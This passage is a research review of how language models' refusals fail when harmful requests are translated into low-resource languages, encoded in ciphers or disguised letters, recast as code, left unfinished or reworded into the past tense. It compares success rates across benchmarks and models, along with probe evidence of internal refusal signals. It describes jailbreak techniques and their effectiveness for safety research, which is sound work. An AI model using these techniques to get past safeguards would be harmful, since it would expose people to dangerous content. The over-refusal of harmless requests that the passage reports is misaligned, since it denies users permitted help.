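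The abstract describes the refusal mechanism as "intact but untriggered", which fits both hypotheses, because a working refusal mechanism would also go untriggered if the model failed to see the harm. When Ifebi and colleagues classified the failures layer by layer, most were "mixed", with both the harm signal and the refusal signal weakened. A few in the lowest tier were failures to represent harm. None combined a strong harm signal with a suppressed refusal. The disagreement with Aziz and colleagues is partly about terminology, because Aziz and colleagues call a failure with a readable but low harm score an "action failure", while Ifebi and colleagues call it "mixed".

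The results for Yoruba do conflict. Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless Yoruba prompts well above chance using the middle layers, whereas the Minionese probes failed in the late layers. The information may be present in the middle layers and then fade, or the Alpaca prompts may have made the task too easy. Running the matched pairs through the middle-layer test would help settle this.

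The geometric evidence in *Minionese* is harder to interpret. Ifebi and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that encodes harm in English and the corresponding direction in each other language. In the lowest tier of languages, the angle was 85 to 90 degrees, or nearly perpendicular, which they take to mean that the harm signal cannot reach a refusal direction aligned with English. But the angle was 40 to 65 degrees even in the best-resourced languages, where refusal mostly works. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a noisy estimate could also produce a large angle. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and made no interventions to test it.

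The newest study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026), does intervene, but on only one model, Qwen2.5 14B, which it tested in Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance in Belarusian to about 1%, as one would expect if the harm signal were present but slightly too weak. In Bashkir and Tajik, compliance fell only to 41% and 43%.

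The clusters of harmful and harmless prompts also overlapped much more in those two languages, with silhouette scores of 0.05 and 0.07 against 0.36 in English. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little reliable effect, even in the language they came from. Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal aligned best with the English direction in layers later than the one she used, and the Tajik signal in earlier layers. Some of the information that seems to be missing may therefore be in other layers. Translation errors could also explain part of the difference, since she checked the machine translations through related languages and not as a native speaker.

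These results suggest that the explanation depends on how scarce the language is. In moderately scarce languages such as Belarusian or Hindi, the model's failure to trigger a refusal explains the results fairly well. In the scarcest languages, the harm signal also seems to degrade, though researchers still dispute how much.

### Languages and tenses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models often answered harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. In earlier work, by contrast, refusal training in English had carried over to other languages. They conjectured that refusal transfers between languages because a concept has similar internal representations in each, but fails to transfer between tenses because different tenses need distinct representations. They did not measure any representations.

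The later findings only partly support the part of the conjecture about languages. Among well-resourced languages, refusal transfers and the refusal directions are roughly parallel, as the conjecture predicts. Bashkir and Tajik also fit, since their directions diverge from English at the layer tested and refusal mostly fails. But Aziz and colleagues found many cases in which the harm could still be detected using a direction shared with English, and the model answered anyway. Shared representation may be necessary for refusal to carry over, but the signal also has to be strong enough.

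The argument about tense has a logical gap. A model must represent tense to answer correctly, but to reply in the right language it must also represent which language it is reading, so distinct representations exist in both cases. Such a representation matters here only if the change of form lowers activation along the directions that lead to refusal, and neither this paper nor any of the probe studies above tested that for tense.

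OpenAI's o1 models show users a summary of their reasoning, which provides one indirect clue. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that in successful attacks, the summaries showed the model acknowledging that the request might be harmful, then often answering because the question was historical. This looks more like the model recognising the possible harm without refusing than failing to see it. The model could also have judged that historical questions are acceptable, which is sometimes correct. In that case the closest parallel would be persuasion, which sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. A summary of written reasoning can't distinguish these possibilities, though a probe might.

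### What each hypothesis means for repair

If the harm signal is present but weak, a developer can use it without teaching the model anything new about harm. A few dozen examples in the target language may be enough to reset a threshold, as in Aziz and colleagues' repair. Another option is a detector that reads the harm signal directly. Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, flagged 45.5%. For Qwen2, the detector did slightly worse than Llama Guard 3, at 54.6% against 59.4%. Both approaches need access to a model's activations, so outsiders can't apply them to a closed model.

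If the signal is missing, a threshold cannot detect the harm. The model would need training to better recognize harm in that form, or a separate system that translates the request or checks the answer. Qwen may need something else in Amharic, where the classifier usually found the harm but the added direction often failed to produce a refusal. Training on complete refusals in Amharic might help, although the experiment did not test this.

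All the measurements described here of the harm signal in unfamiliar forms of input come from translated requests, in open models of at most 14 billion parameters. *Minionese* also includes text in a changed script and sentences that mix two languages, and Ifebi and colleagues propose separate mechanisms for them, but their probe results, separation scores and angles are for ordinary translation. None of the six papers probes Base64, other encodings or changes of tense. The position of the probe could matter even more for encoded text than for translated text, because a model might not represent the meaning of a Base64 request until it starts writing the decoded words. A probe at the end of the prompt would then detect no harm, even though the model can answer the request.

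## Do languages with little training data still open a gap?

In 2023, anyone could use Google Translate to get GPT-4 to answer many of the harmful requests it refused in English. Translating requests works much less well on the leading models of 2025 and 2026, at least in languages such as Swahili and Bengali. In scarcer languages such as Yoruba, several models from 2025 still answered far more harmful requests than they did in English.

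### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard English test set, into twelve languages. They sent each translation to GPT-4 with no added jailbreak text, translated the reply back into English and labelled it by hand as an answer, a refusal or unclear.

GPT-4 answered 0.96% of the requests in English, 53.08% in Zulu, 43.08% in Scots Gaelic, 28.85% in Hmong and 15.96% in Guarani. Among the eight languages with more training data, the highest rate was 13.27%, in Bengali. Using Zulu alone worked about as well as a popular role-play jailbreak template, which got answers to 55.77% of the same requests.

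The paper's best-known figure, 79%, combines the four low-resource languages. It counts a request as answered if GPT-4 answered it in at least one of the four, which represents an attacker who keeps trying languages until one works. The combined figure can't be lower than the best single one, and it is higher whenever some requests fail in Zulu but succeed in another language. If the other three languages had succeeded only where Zulu did, the total would have stayed at 53%. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, it would have been

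1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) ≈ 0.84

The observed 79% is close to this, so the requests that got through differed a good deal between languages. Four attempts alone don't explain the result, because the same calculation gave only 21.92% for the four mid-resource languages and 10.96% for the four high-resource ones.

Deng and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2023 with MultiJail, a set of just over 300 harmful requests in English and nine other languages. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), they found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

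### A replication with newer models

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) mainly compares English and Korean requests about national security, but an appendix reruns MultiJail on 13 newer models. Across 81,900 prompt-response pairs, the models gave unsafe replies to 24.5% of requests in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), a gap of 2.3 percentage points compared with the earlier threefold difference.

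For GPT-5.2, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was half a point or less in either direction. The appendix states that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro is 2.8. Four open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and Llama 4) were 0.1 to 1.5 points safer in the low-resource languages, and Gemma 2 9B was 0.7 points less safe.

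The remaining three models had large gaps: 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for EXAONE 3.5 7.8B and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other ten average about zero, so these three account for nearly all of the average gap. The appendix describes all 13 models as releases from 2025 and 2026, but EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and both versions tested are small. Mistral Large 3 is neither old nor small, so age and size can't be the only reasons for a gap.

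The appendix also reports that the overall difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.24), which is hard to reconcile with the sample size. With more than 20,000 replies in each group, a difference of 2.3 points should be clearly significant unless the test treated each model as a single observation. The average gap is probably real, small and concentrated in a few models, and this p-value is not enough reason to call it zero.

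Although the gap was small, the models on average still gave unsafe replies to more than a fifth of the requests in the best-resourced languages.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, also found that translation alone now mostly fails. They tested seven commercial models on 47 MultiJail requests in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, keeping only requests whose meaning machine translation had preserved well. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 13.0% in Swahili and 17.4% (about eight answers) in isiZulu. But every model had its lowest rate in English. The effect of language on harmful answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), though with so few requests the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

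### Which languages count as low-resource?

Researchers disagree on which languages count as low-resource. MultiJail classifies Bengali as low-resource, but Yong and colleagues classified it as mid-resource. The replication therefore included none of the four languages in which GPT-4 had failed most often.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests languages with less training data. It covers seven African languages, of which Swahili has the most. One part uses 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, an English test set. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these requests without changing the content, and GPT-4.1 labelled each reply. The table shows how often five models gave a harmful answer, along with the MultiJail gap for models that were also in the replication.

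| Model | MultiJail gap in points (Lee and colleagues) | English | Swahili | Igbo | Chichewa | Yoruba | Average of all seven African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 | 1% | 0% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | 7% | 9% | 22% | 29% | 27% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 | 0% | 8% | 22% | 14% | 30% | 19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not tested | 2% | 11% | 34% | 47% | 58% | 32% |
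| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | 2% | 1% | 7% | 3% | 7% | 4% |

Each percentage is based on 100 requests, so differences of a few points mean little. Llama 4 and DeepSeek had no gap on MultiJail. Their rates in Swahili, which both benchmarks include, were also fairly close to their English rates, but in Yoruba the share of requests they answered was 20 to 30 points higher than in English. The choice of languages therefore explains much of the disagreement between the two studies.

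The size of the gap also depends on the model. GPT-5.2 has at most a small gap on either benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest gap in the table and Claude Opus 4.8 one of the smallest, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to others from the same developer. Newer models generally do better. GPT-4o averaged 15% over the African languages, while GPT-5.2 averaged 3%.

Lee and colleagues found a similar divide between models in Korean, which has far more training data than Yoruba. When they asked for harmful content directly, closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while five general-purpose open models complied 6.0 points more often.

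Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review that a multilingual safety gap persists. The newer evidence they cite includes IndicJR, a benchmark of 12 Indic languages that found weaker safety in languages with less training data. Their review also relies on results for GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4, which provide little evidence about the latest models.

### Replies that miss the request

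Models give fewer harmful answers in some of the languages with the least training data than in better-resourced ones, often because they don't understand the request. GPT-4 answered fewer harmful requests in Hmong than in Zulu, but it also refused only 4.62% of those in Hmong, the lowest refusal rate of any language in the study. Another 66.53% of its Hmong replies were unclear. GPT-4 might name the language, translate the request into English, repeat itself, or mistake a computer "script" for the script of a play. Excluding unclear replies, it answered 86% of harmful requests in Hmong and 76% in Zulu. In terms of the three-factor formula given earlier, GPT-4's poor understanding of Hmong hid how rarely it refused.

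Akinode and colleagues give such replies their own label, "deflected". They averaged the results for 16 models over three sets of prompts:

| Reply to a harmful request | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Language hardly changed the rate of harmful answers, but refusals fell by 15 points. Replies that missed the request made up most of the difference.

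Native speakers saw the same thing in a smaller sample of replies from five models. They judged 21.6% of the Amharic replies harmful, compared with 29.2% of the Swahili ones. The lower rate doesn't show that the models were safer in Amharic, because they refused only 15.2% of the Amharic requests, compared with 61.6% of the Swahili ones. Most of the Amharic replies, 63.2%, were off target. Akinode and colleagues suspect that the Ge'ez script is partly responsible, because models split it into tokens much less efficiently than Latin text.

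Results on harmless requests confirm that understanding is a problem. GPT-4o's replies missed 13% of the benchmark's harmless requests in English and 40% in Yoruba, and Claude Opus 4.8's missed 16% and 39%.

The MultiJail replication's appendix gives only unsafe rates, so it doesn't rule out that misunderstanding also explains why the replication found so little. But GPT-5.2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 deflected at most 4% of TukaBench's translated requests in Swahili, so misunderstanding is unlikely to hide a large gap for these models, at least in that language.

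Minionese, the 18-language benchmark whose probe results appeared in the previous section, has the opposite problem. Ifebi and colleagues count every coherent reply that is not a refusal as a success. Their coherence check covers the reply's language, characters and length, but not whether it addresses the request. By this measure, the success rate of ordinary translation attacks on Llama 3.1 8B rose from about 8% in the best-resourced tier to over 70% in the two lowest tiers, and reached 100% in Yoruba. The average in the lowest tier was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 35% for Aya Expanse 8B.

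Lee and colleagues measured a gap of only 17.4 points for the same Llama model. Part of the difference comes from the languages, since Minionese includes Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic and Guarani. Part probably comes from the scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 58% of TukaBench's translated requests in Yoruba, but counting deflections as successes would raise this to 80%. Llama, a small model from 2024, probably misunderstands more requests than Haiku does, so its 100% in Yoruba shows that it almost never refused, but not how often it gave harmful help.

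As models learn a language, some of the replies that were deflections can become harmful answers. Grok 3 deflected 50% of the Amharic requests in one TukaBench set, and Grok 4.3 deflected 27%. Refusals became more common, but harmful answers also rose, from 13.1% to 18.4%.

Poor translation can lower an attack's success rate, just as a model's poor understanding of the language can. In longer conversations, Marx and Dunaiski found that isiXhosa and isiZulu gave lower success rates than English, along with more irrelevant or garbled replies. When native speakers corrected the translations and continued the conversations themselves, success rose by about 12 points in both languages. Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor, but success also rose by 15 points in English, where there was no translation to correct, so the speakers' ability to adapt to each reply may account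 for much of the gain.

### Mixed languages and changed scripts

People who speak several languages often mix them within a sentence, which is called code-switching. In Minionese, code-switched requests succeeded at moderate to high rates in every tier, and the rates differed less between tiers than under full translation. In Yoruba, for example, the rate was 82% for Llama and 62% for Aya. Lemofouet and colleagues cite an earlier study in which mixed-language requests succeeded 67.23% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 40.34% against GPT-4.

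TukaBench got different results with newer and larger models. Mixing English into requests made deflections less common than when the same requests were entirely in an African language, presumably because the models understood more. But harmful answers also became slightly less common, by an average of 0.9 to 7.9 points across the six models tested, so the extra understanding seems to have led mostly to refusals. Another difference is that Minionese produced its mixed sentences automatically, while native speakers checked and corrected TukaBench's.

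Ifebi and colleagues also rewrote translated requests in a different script. Korean requests in Latin letters succeeded 99% of the time on Llama and 98% on Aya, and Chinese ones succeeded 97% of the time on Llama. For Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic, the rate fell to zero on Aya and Qwen. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that vulnerability to this change depends on a language's usual script. But the zeros are strange because both languages already use the Latin alphabet, so the conversion should have changed little. Ordinary translations had succeeded on Qwen 75% of the time in Yoruba and 90% in Scottish Gaelic. An error in the conversion or scoring could produce such a drop, so the script results need an independent check.

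Neither kind of alteration can explain why TukaBench's translated requests revealed gaps that the MultiJail replication did not, because both used ordinary translation.

### Local names and institutions

A translated benchmark usually keeps its American or European setting. Akinode and colleagues therefore adapted the same 100 requests to African contexts, adding local names and institutions, and found that models gave more harmful answers. They conclude that translation-only tests underestimate the risk.

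But the adapted requests also worked better in English. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate in English rose from 2% to 17%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0% to 12%. As a result, the gap between English and the African languages shrank from 30 points to 21 for Haiku and from 19 to 8 for DeepSeek. Local content seems to have weakened refusals in general, without increasing the effect of the language itself. The adapted requests were also more detailed than the originals, so the local references may not be the only cause.

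The difference was smaller still on a third set of 343 requests, which people based in Nigeria wrote from scratch, at 7 points for Haiku and −2 for DeepSeek. The selection of these requests also complicates the comparison, because the researchers had discarded those that GPT-5.2 easily refused in English.

This also explains why the combined averages above show such a small rise in harmful answers. They pool all three sets, and in two of them the English rate was already high. On the plainly translated requests alone, the nine models with separate results gave harmful answers about 6% of the time in English and 15% in the African languages.

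Lee and colleagues found the opposite effect of local content in Korea. When they replaced American institutions and places with Korean ones but kept the harmful aim, their harm score for English prompts fell in all 14 models. But in CAGE, another benchmark with prompts adapted to Korea, the adapted prompts produced more successful attacks than direct translations. Lee and colleagues had human experts adapt prompts about national security, whereas CAGE used a language model to write prompts across broader kinds of harm. The studies differ in so many ways that the effect of local content could depend on the country, the subject or how the researchers wrote the prompts.

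## What do encodings, tenses and unusual formats show?

Some attacks turn a request into something that hardly looks like language, such as a cipher or a computer program, while others leave it in plain English and change only the tense. Published results only partly support the idea that refusal fails more often the less a request resembles ordinary prose. That pattern would be expected if refusal fails because safety training consists mostly of ordinary requests. In 2024, seven of eight models answered more than half of a set of harmful requests reworded to be about the past. In a 2026 test, four small models refused about nine in ten harmful requests in disguised letters, along with many harmless ones.

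### Ciphers and disguised letters

In the best-known cipher study, *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) sent harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in Morse code, the Caesar cipher (which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet) and ASCII codes (the numbers computers use for characters). Their prompts also told the model it was an expert in the code and showed it three sample exchanges with unsafe answers. On 199 requests about crime, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 55.3% in Morse, 73.4% in the Caesar cipher and 68.3% in ASCII. It gave no unsafe answers when the same requests came in plain English without the expert role or sample exchanges.

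GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a smaller share of unsafe replies in ASCII than GPT-4 did, at 37.2%, mainly because it understood less. Human reviewers found 48% of a sample of its ASCII replies natural and relevant, compared with 100% of GPT-4's. Dividing each model's unsafe rate by its relevance rate suggests that about three quarters of GPT-3.5 Turbo's relevant replies were unsafe, compared with about two thirds of GPT-4's. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different samples.

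The code was only part of the cause. GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time when Yuan and colleagues kept the role and the unsafe examples but wrote everything in plain English. When they replaced the unsafe examples with harmless ones, the rate fell to 39.7% in Morse, 25.6% in the Caesar cipher, 2.0% in ASCII and 1.0% in plain English. Much of the attack's success therefore came from showing the model examples of compliance, which is closer to competing objectives than to a training gap.

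The code still mattered. When the prompt included the unsafe examples but not the role, GPT-4 answered only 1.0% of the requests in plain English but 53% to 61% of those in the three codes. GPT-4 in 2023 seems to have had a training gap for encoded text, which the rest of the prompt widened. Claude 2, an Anthropic model from the same year, gave relevant replies to 96% of the ASCII requests and no unsafe replies, so a format can be a training gap in one model but not in another of similar age.

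Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports that frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still answer some harmful requests in encoded conversations. In addition, 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) rely on ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers who were attacking deployed safeguards. But ciphers may be useful mainly for hiding text from a separate filter, so their popularity with testers isn't direct evidence of a gap in the model's own refusals.

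Some evidence suggests that models react to harm while they decode. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested models on decrypting harmful and harmless texts in four simple ciphers, and found that they did worse on the harmful ones. A model that could not detect the harm should decode both equally well, unless the harmful texts were harder to decode for some other reason.

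Most cipher studies send only harmful requests, so a model that refuses all encoded text gets an excellent score. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The models date from 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models.

In the main encoding, Zhang and colleagues replaced letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets. They also added text around each request to announce the encoding and ask the model to work with it. To separate the effects of these two changes, they put the same text around requests in ordinary letters. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmful requests that the model refused, followed by the share of harmless requests that it refused.

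| Model | Plain request | Announcement, ordinary letters | Announcement, disguised letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% / 10% | 99% / 83% | 98% / 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% / 11% | 92% / 12% | 88% / 33% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96% / 16% | 98% / 46% | 93% / 50% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 37% / 1% | 60% / 12% | 91% / 64% |

In the last column, Llama refused practically everything, including the harmless requests, so its refusals covered this form but no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. The results for harmful requests alone don't reveal this. They make all four models seem safe, and Mistral seem far safer than in plain English.

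Most of Llama's over-refusal came from the announcement alone, with no letters disguised. In Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the disguised letters caused the change. The announcement made Llama refuse more, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that surrounding plain English with talk of a cipher helped to get answers from GPT-4. Developers may since have trained models to refuse prompts that look like cipher attacks, but neither study tests this.

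The results were different for a second encoding, which used the bold letters that mathematicians use as symbols. Computers store these as separate characters from ordinary letters. Tülu could read this text perfectly and refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but it also refused only 44% of the harmful ones, which fits the definition of a training gap. Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones. Qwen's refusals held up fairly well, at 86% of the harmful requests and 9% of the harmless ones. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters at all and refused everything.

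Human readers can read both encodings at a glance, so the two are about equally close to ordinary text for them, but Tülu refused about nine in ten harmful requests in one and fewer than half in the other. Tülu may not have given harmful help with every request it failed to refuse. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often it did, because their automated judge also flagged 61% to 70% of the replies to harmless plain requests.

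They also followed Tülu 3 through three stages of training after pretraining. The difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 in disguised letters. So the training carried over to the disguised letters, but the difference there remained about 35 points smaller than in plain text.

### Requests recast as code

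Program code provides the clearest evidence that distance matters. *CodeAttack* (2024) recasts harmful requests as code for the model to complete, and reports success rates above 80% on every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and models from the Llama 2 series. When the researchers varied the form of the code, the attack succeeded more often the further the code was from natural language, as mismatched generalization predicts.

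But the task changed along with the appearance of the text. A request for an explanation became a request to finish a program, which models do often in training. Some of the success could come from this tendency to complete code, which would be a case of competing objectives. A test of distance alone would have to use the same task in each version.

All the named models are old. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. Small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they could not follow complicated instructions and went off topic. Given the general decline, the 80% figure is a poor guide to current models, but the decline is an average over many methods and doesn't establish how well code in particular still works.

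### Unfinished sentences

A request can also be in ordinary English but stop mid-sentence. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, compared 210 complete harmful questions with versions that broke off after a phrase leading into an answer. They tested nine kinds of lead-in phrase on chat models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families.

Their first hypothesis was that unfinished requests would succeed more often, and on average they did. The success rate rose from 26.4% to 38.4% when any trace of harmful content counted as a success, and from 13.8% to 25.0% with a stricter threshold, halfway up the judge's harmfulness scale. Three other judges, one of them human, gave different absolute rates for Llama, but unfinished requests succeeded more often under all three.

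The second hypothesis was that the attack works best where a refusal would be an awkward way to continue the sentence. Success did vary widely with the connecting phrase, and phrases that introduced a hypothetical or a correction made the models safer than complete questions did. Kim and colleagues suggest that a correction prompts the model to re-evaluate what came before, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

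They also expected models to finish the sentence before refusing, and most refusals did come after it ended. In a follow-up, they amplified internal units whose activity is associated with sentence endings. A moderate increase produced more immediate refusals, while a larger one made the model produce unrelated text. The rise in immediate refusals supports the idea that the unfinished sentence itself delays refusal. This delay also fits the earlier finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of an answer, because here those tokens have to complete a sentence the user began.

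This may be a training gap, since refusal examples presumably respond mostly to complete requests, and an unfinished one may well lie outside what they cover. But the tendency to finish a sentence also works directly against refusal, which would make this a case of competing objectives. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The effect of leaving a question unfinished also depends on the chat template, which marks the end of the user's turn. Without the template, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 32.9% of the time with complete questions and 57.9% with unfinished ones. With it, the rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.2%. Kim and colleagues correctly point out that the direction is the same, but a difference of 1.5 points is very small. For Qwen3 4B, the rate rose from 42.4% to 65.5% even with the template. For Llama, then, most of the problem arises when the model receives raw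 text to continue. People who run an open-weight model themselves can give it raw text, but ordinary users of a chat service cannot.

Kim and colleagues trained Llama to refuse unfinished requests with three connecting phrases, but refusals clearly improved for only one of them. They improved little for most kinds of phrase not included in the training. The model seems to have learned to react to particular words, so a gap can remain even when the training data includes some examples of unfinished requests.

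### The past tense

Changing the tense of a request is about the smallest possible change to its form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each one as a question about the past. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted it as answered if at least one reply was unsafe. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the results for their eight main models, as judged by GPT-4.

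| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Success rates for the past tense were lower with Llama 3 70B as a second judge, ranging from 9% to 66% across models, but there was still a large rise in every model. Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single rewording succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o.

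The models at the two ends of the range are special cases. Llama 3 had a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) that told it to avoid harmful content, while most of the other models had only their default prompts. R2D2, an open model trained to resist machine-found strings of characters, still answered 23% of the direct requests. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

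The rewordings also changed more than the tense. Many of the original requests were commands to produce something, such as a plan or a tutorial, while the rewordings were questions about what people had done. Some models may learn to refuse short commands specifically (see the earlier section on training data).

The future-tense results give some idea of how much this matters, because those rewordings presumably also turned commands into questions. Averaged over the eight models, the success rate was 4% for direct requests, 42% for the future tense and 72% for the past tense, so more than half of the past-tense increase also occurred with the future tense. The exact future-tense instructions are undocumented, because the appendix prints the past-tense instructions in their place. This looks like a copying error, since the two sets of results differ so much.

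The effect of tense also varies by model. Past-tense requests succeeded 53% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 5% for future-tense requests, but the two tenses worked about equally well against R2D2, so a single explanation may not fit every model.

### Grammar or history?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons why the past tense works better than the future tense. The safety training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, which would leave a gap in coverage. Or the model may interpret a question about the past as historical, and so as less harmful. In that case, the attack would work because of how the model judges the request's content, not because a form of input is missing from its training.

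The second reading is quite plausible. Historians, journalists and teachers ask how people committed crimes or made weapons, and a general answer is often legitimate. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that the attack sometimes struggled with very specific requests, such as one for a poem glorifying a particular event, and worked better when a request called for general knowledge. This is roughly what we would expect if the model were answering a historical question, because a history can include general knowledge but not a new poem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain the lower success in categories such as harassment and sexual content differently. They suggest that these requests contain more telltale words, which are enough to trigger a refusal in any tense.

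They favour the coverage explanation, and cite as evidence that refusals improved after they trained a model on past-tense examples. But refusals would improve under either explanation, because this training could equally teach a model to refuse requests in a tense it had not seen or to stop treating historical questions as harmless.

To tell the explanations apart, an experiment would need to vary grammar and subject separately. Take a harmless request about bread:

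- "How did people bake bread in the 1920s?" has a past tense and a historical subject.
- "It is 1920. How do people bake bread?" has a historical subject in the present tense.
- "I wanted to ask how to bake bread" has a past tense, but the user wants a recipe now.
- "How do I bake bread?" has neither.

Researchers could write such sets of four for the requests in a standard test and measure how often a model refuses each version. If the gap depends on tense, refusals should drop whenever the verb is in the past tense, even if the user plainly wants help now. If it depends on the historical subject, refusals should drop for that subject in either tense.

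A drop in refusals for historical subjects would still leave some doubt about the cause, because the safety training might lack refusals of historical requests. To test whether the model judges what an answer would contain, the researchers could compare questions whose answers are of purely historical interest with questions whose answers would work just as well today. A model that judges content should answer the first group and refuse the second, or at least leave out the usable details. If it gives full instructions in both cases, it has either failed to judge the content or judged it badly.

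Researchers could check coverage more directly for models with open training data, such as OLMo 2. They could count the past-tense requests among the refusal examples, then retrain the model with equal numbers of past-tense and present-tense requests.

The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the grammar is the problem, more varied training examples should help with little downside. If the model is judging historical questions too leniently, a developer has to teach it to distinguish them from requests for instructions, because training it to refuse the past tense indiscriminately would block legitimate questions.

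### The same meaning in different structures

Ciphers, code and changes of tense all raise the question of whether a model treats two versions of a request alike. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, turn this into a definition. They link each input x in one form to an input y in another form, such as a sentence and its translation. The two must have the same core meaning and must be equally harmful. A system is safe with respect to this link if

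safe response to x ⇒ safe response to y

for every linked pair. This is a test of consistency. A model that answered every harmful request in both forms would pass, so one also has to know how often it refuses the ordinary form.

Broomfield and colleagues mention changes of tense as one way to exploit this weakness. But a past-tense question meets their conditions only if it is as harmful as the original, and under the historical reading it is less harmful. Ciphers fit the definition better, because decoding recovers the same request word for word.

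Their experiments test distance more directly than a comparison between separate studies, because they used the same 500 harmful instructions as plain text, as a picture of the text, and as several pictures that each showed a piece of the text. Any harmful engagement counted as success, which is a lenient standard, and the six models date from 2024. For GPT-4o, success rose with each step away from plain text, from 10% to 13% to 37%. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 9% to 3% to 2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 3% to 72%, then fell to 30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 1% to 0% to 25%. The pictures were effective attacks on most of the models, but no single ordering by distance fits all of them.

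Averages can hide these differences. In a separate text-only test, Broomfield and colleagues sent requests either in one message or over several turns of a conversation. Overall success was similar, at 21.0% for single messages and 24.1% for conversations. But of the attacks that succeeded on Claude 3 Opus, a test using only single messages would have missed the 41.7% that worked only over several turns, and a test using only conversations would have missed the 8.3% that worked only in a single message.

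Under the three-factor formula, distance is a poor predictor because a more unusual format can reduce understanding as well as refusal. When Broomfield and colleagues put Welsh and Tamil instructions into pictures, the models understood only 2.83% of them, compared with 44.82% when the instructions were in text. Combining the two unusual features also weakened the attack on average, as these pictures succeeded 8.58% of the time, compared with 22.35% for pictures of English text.

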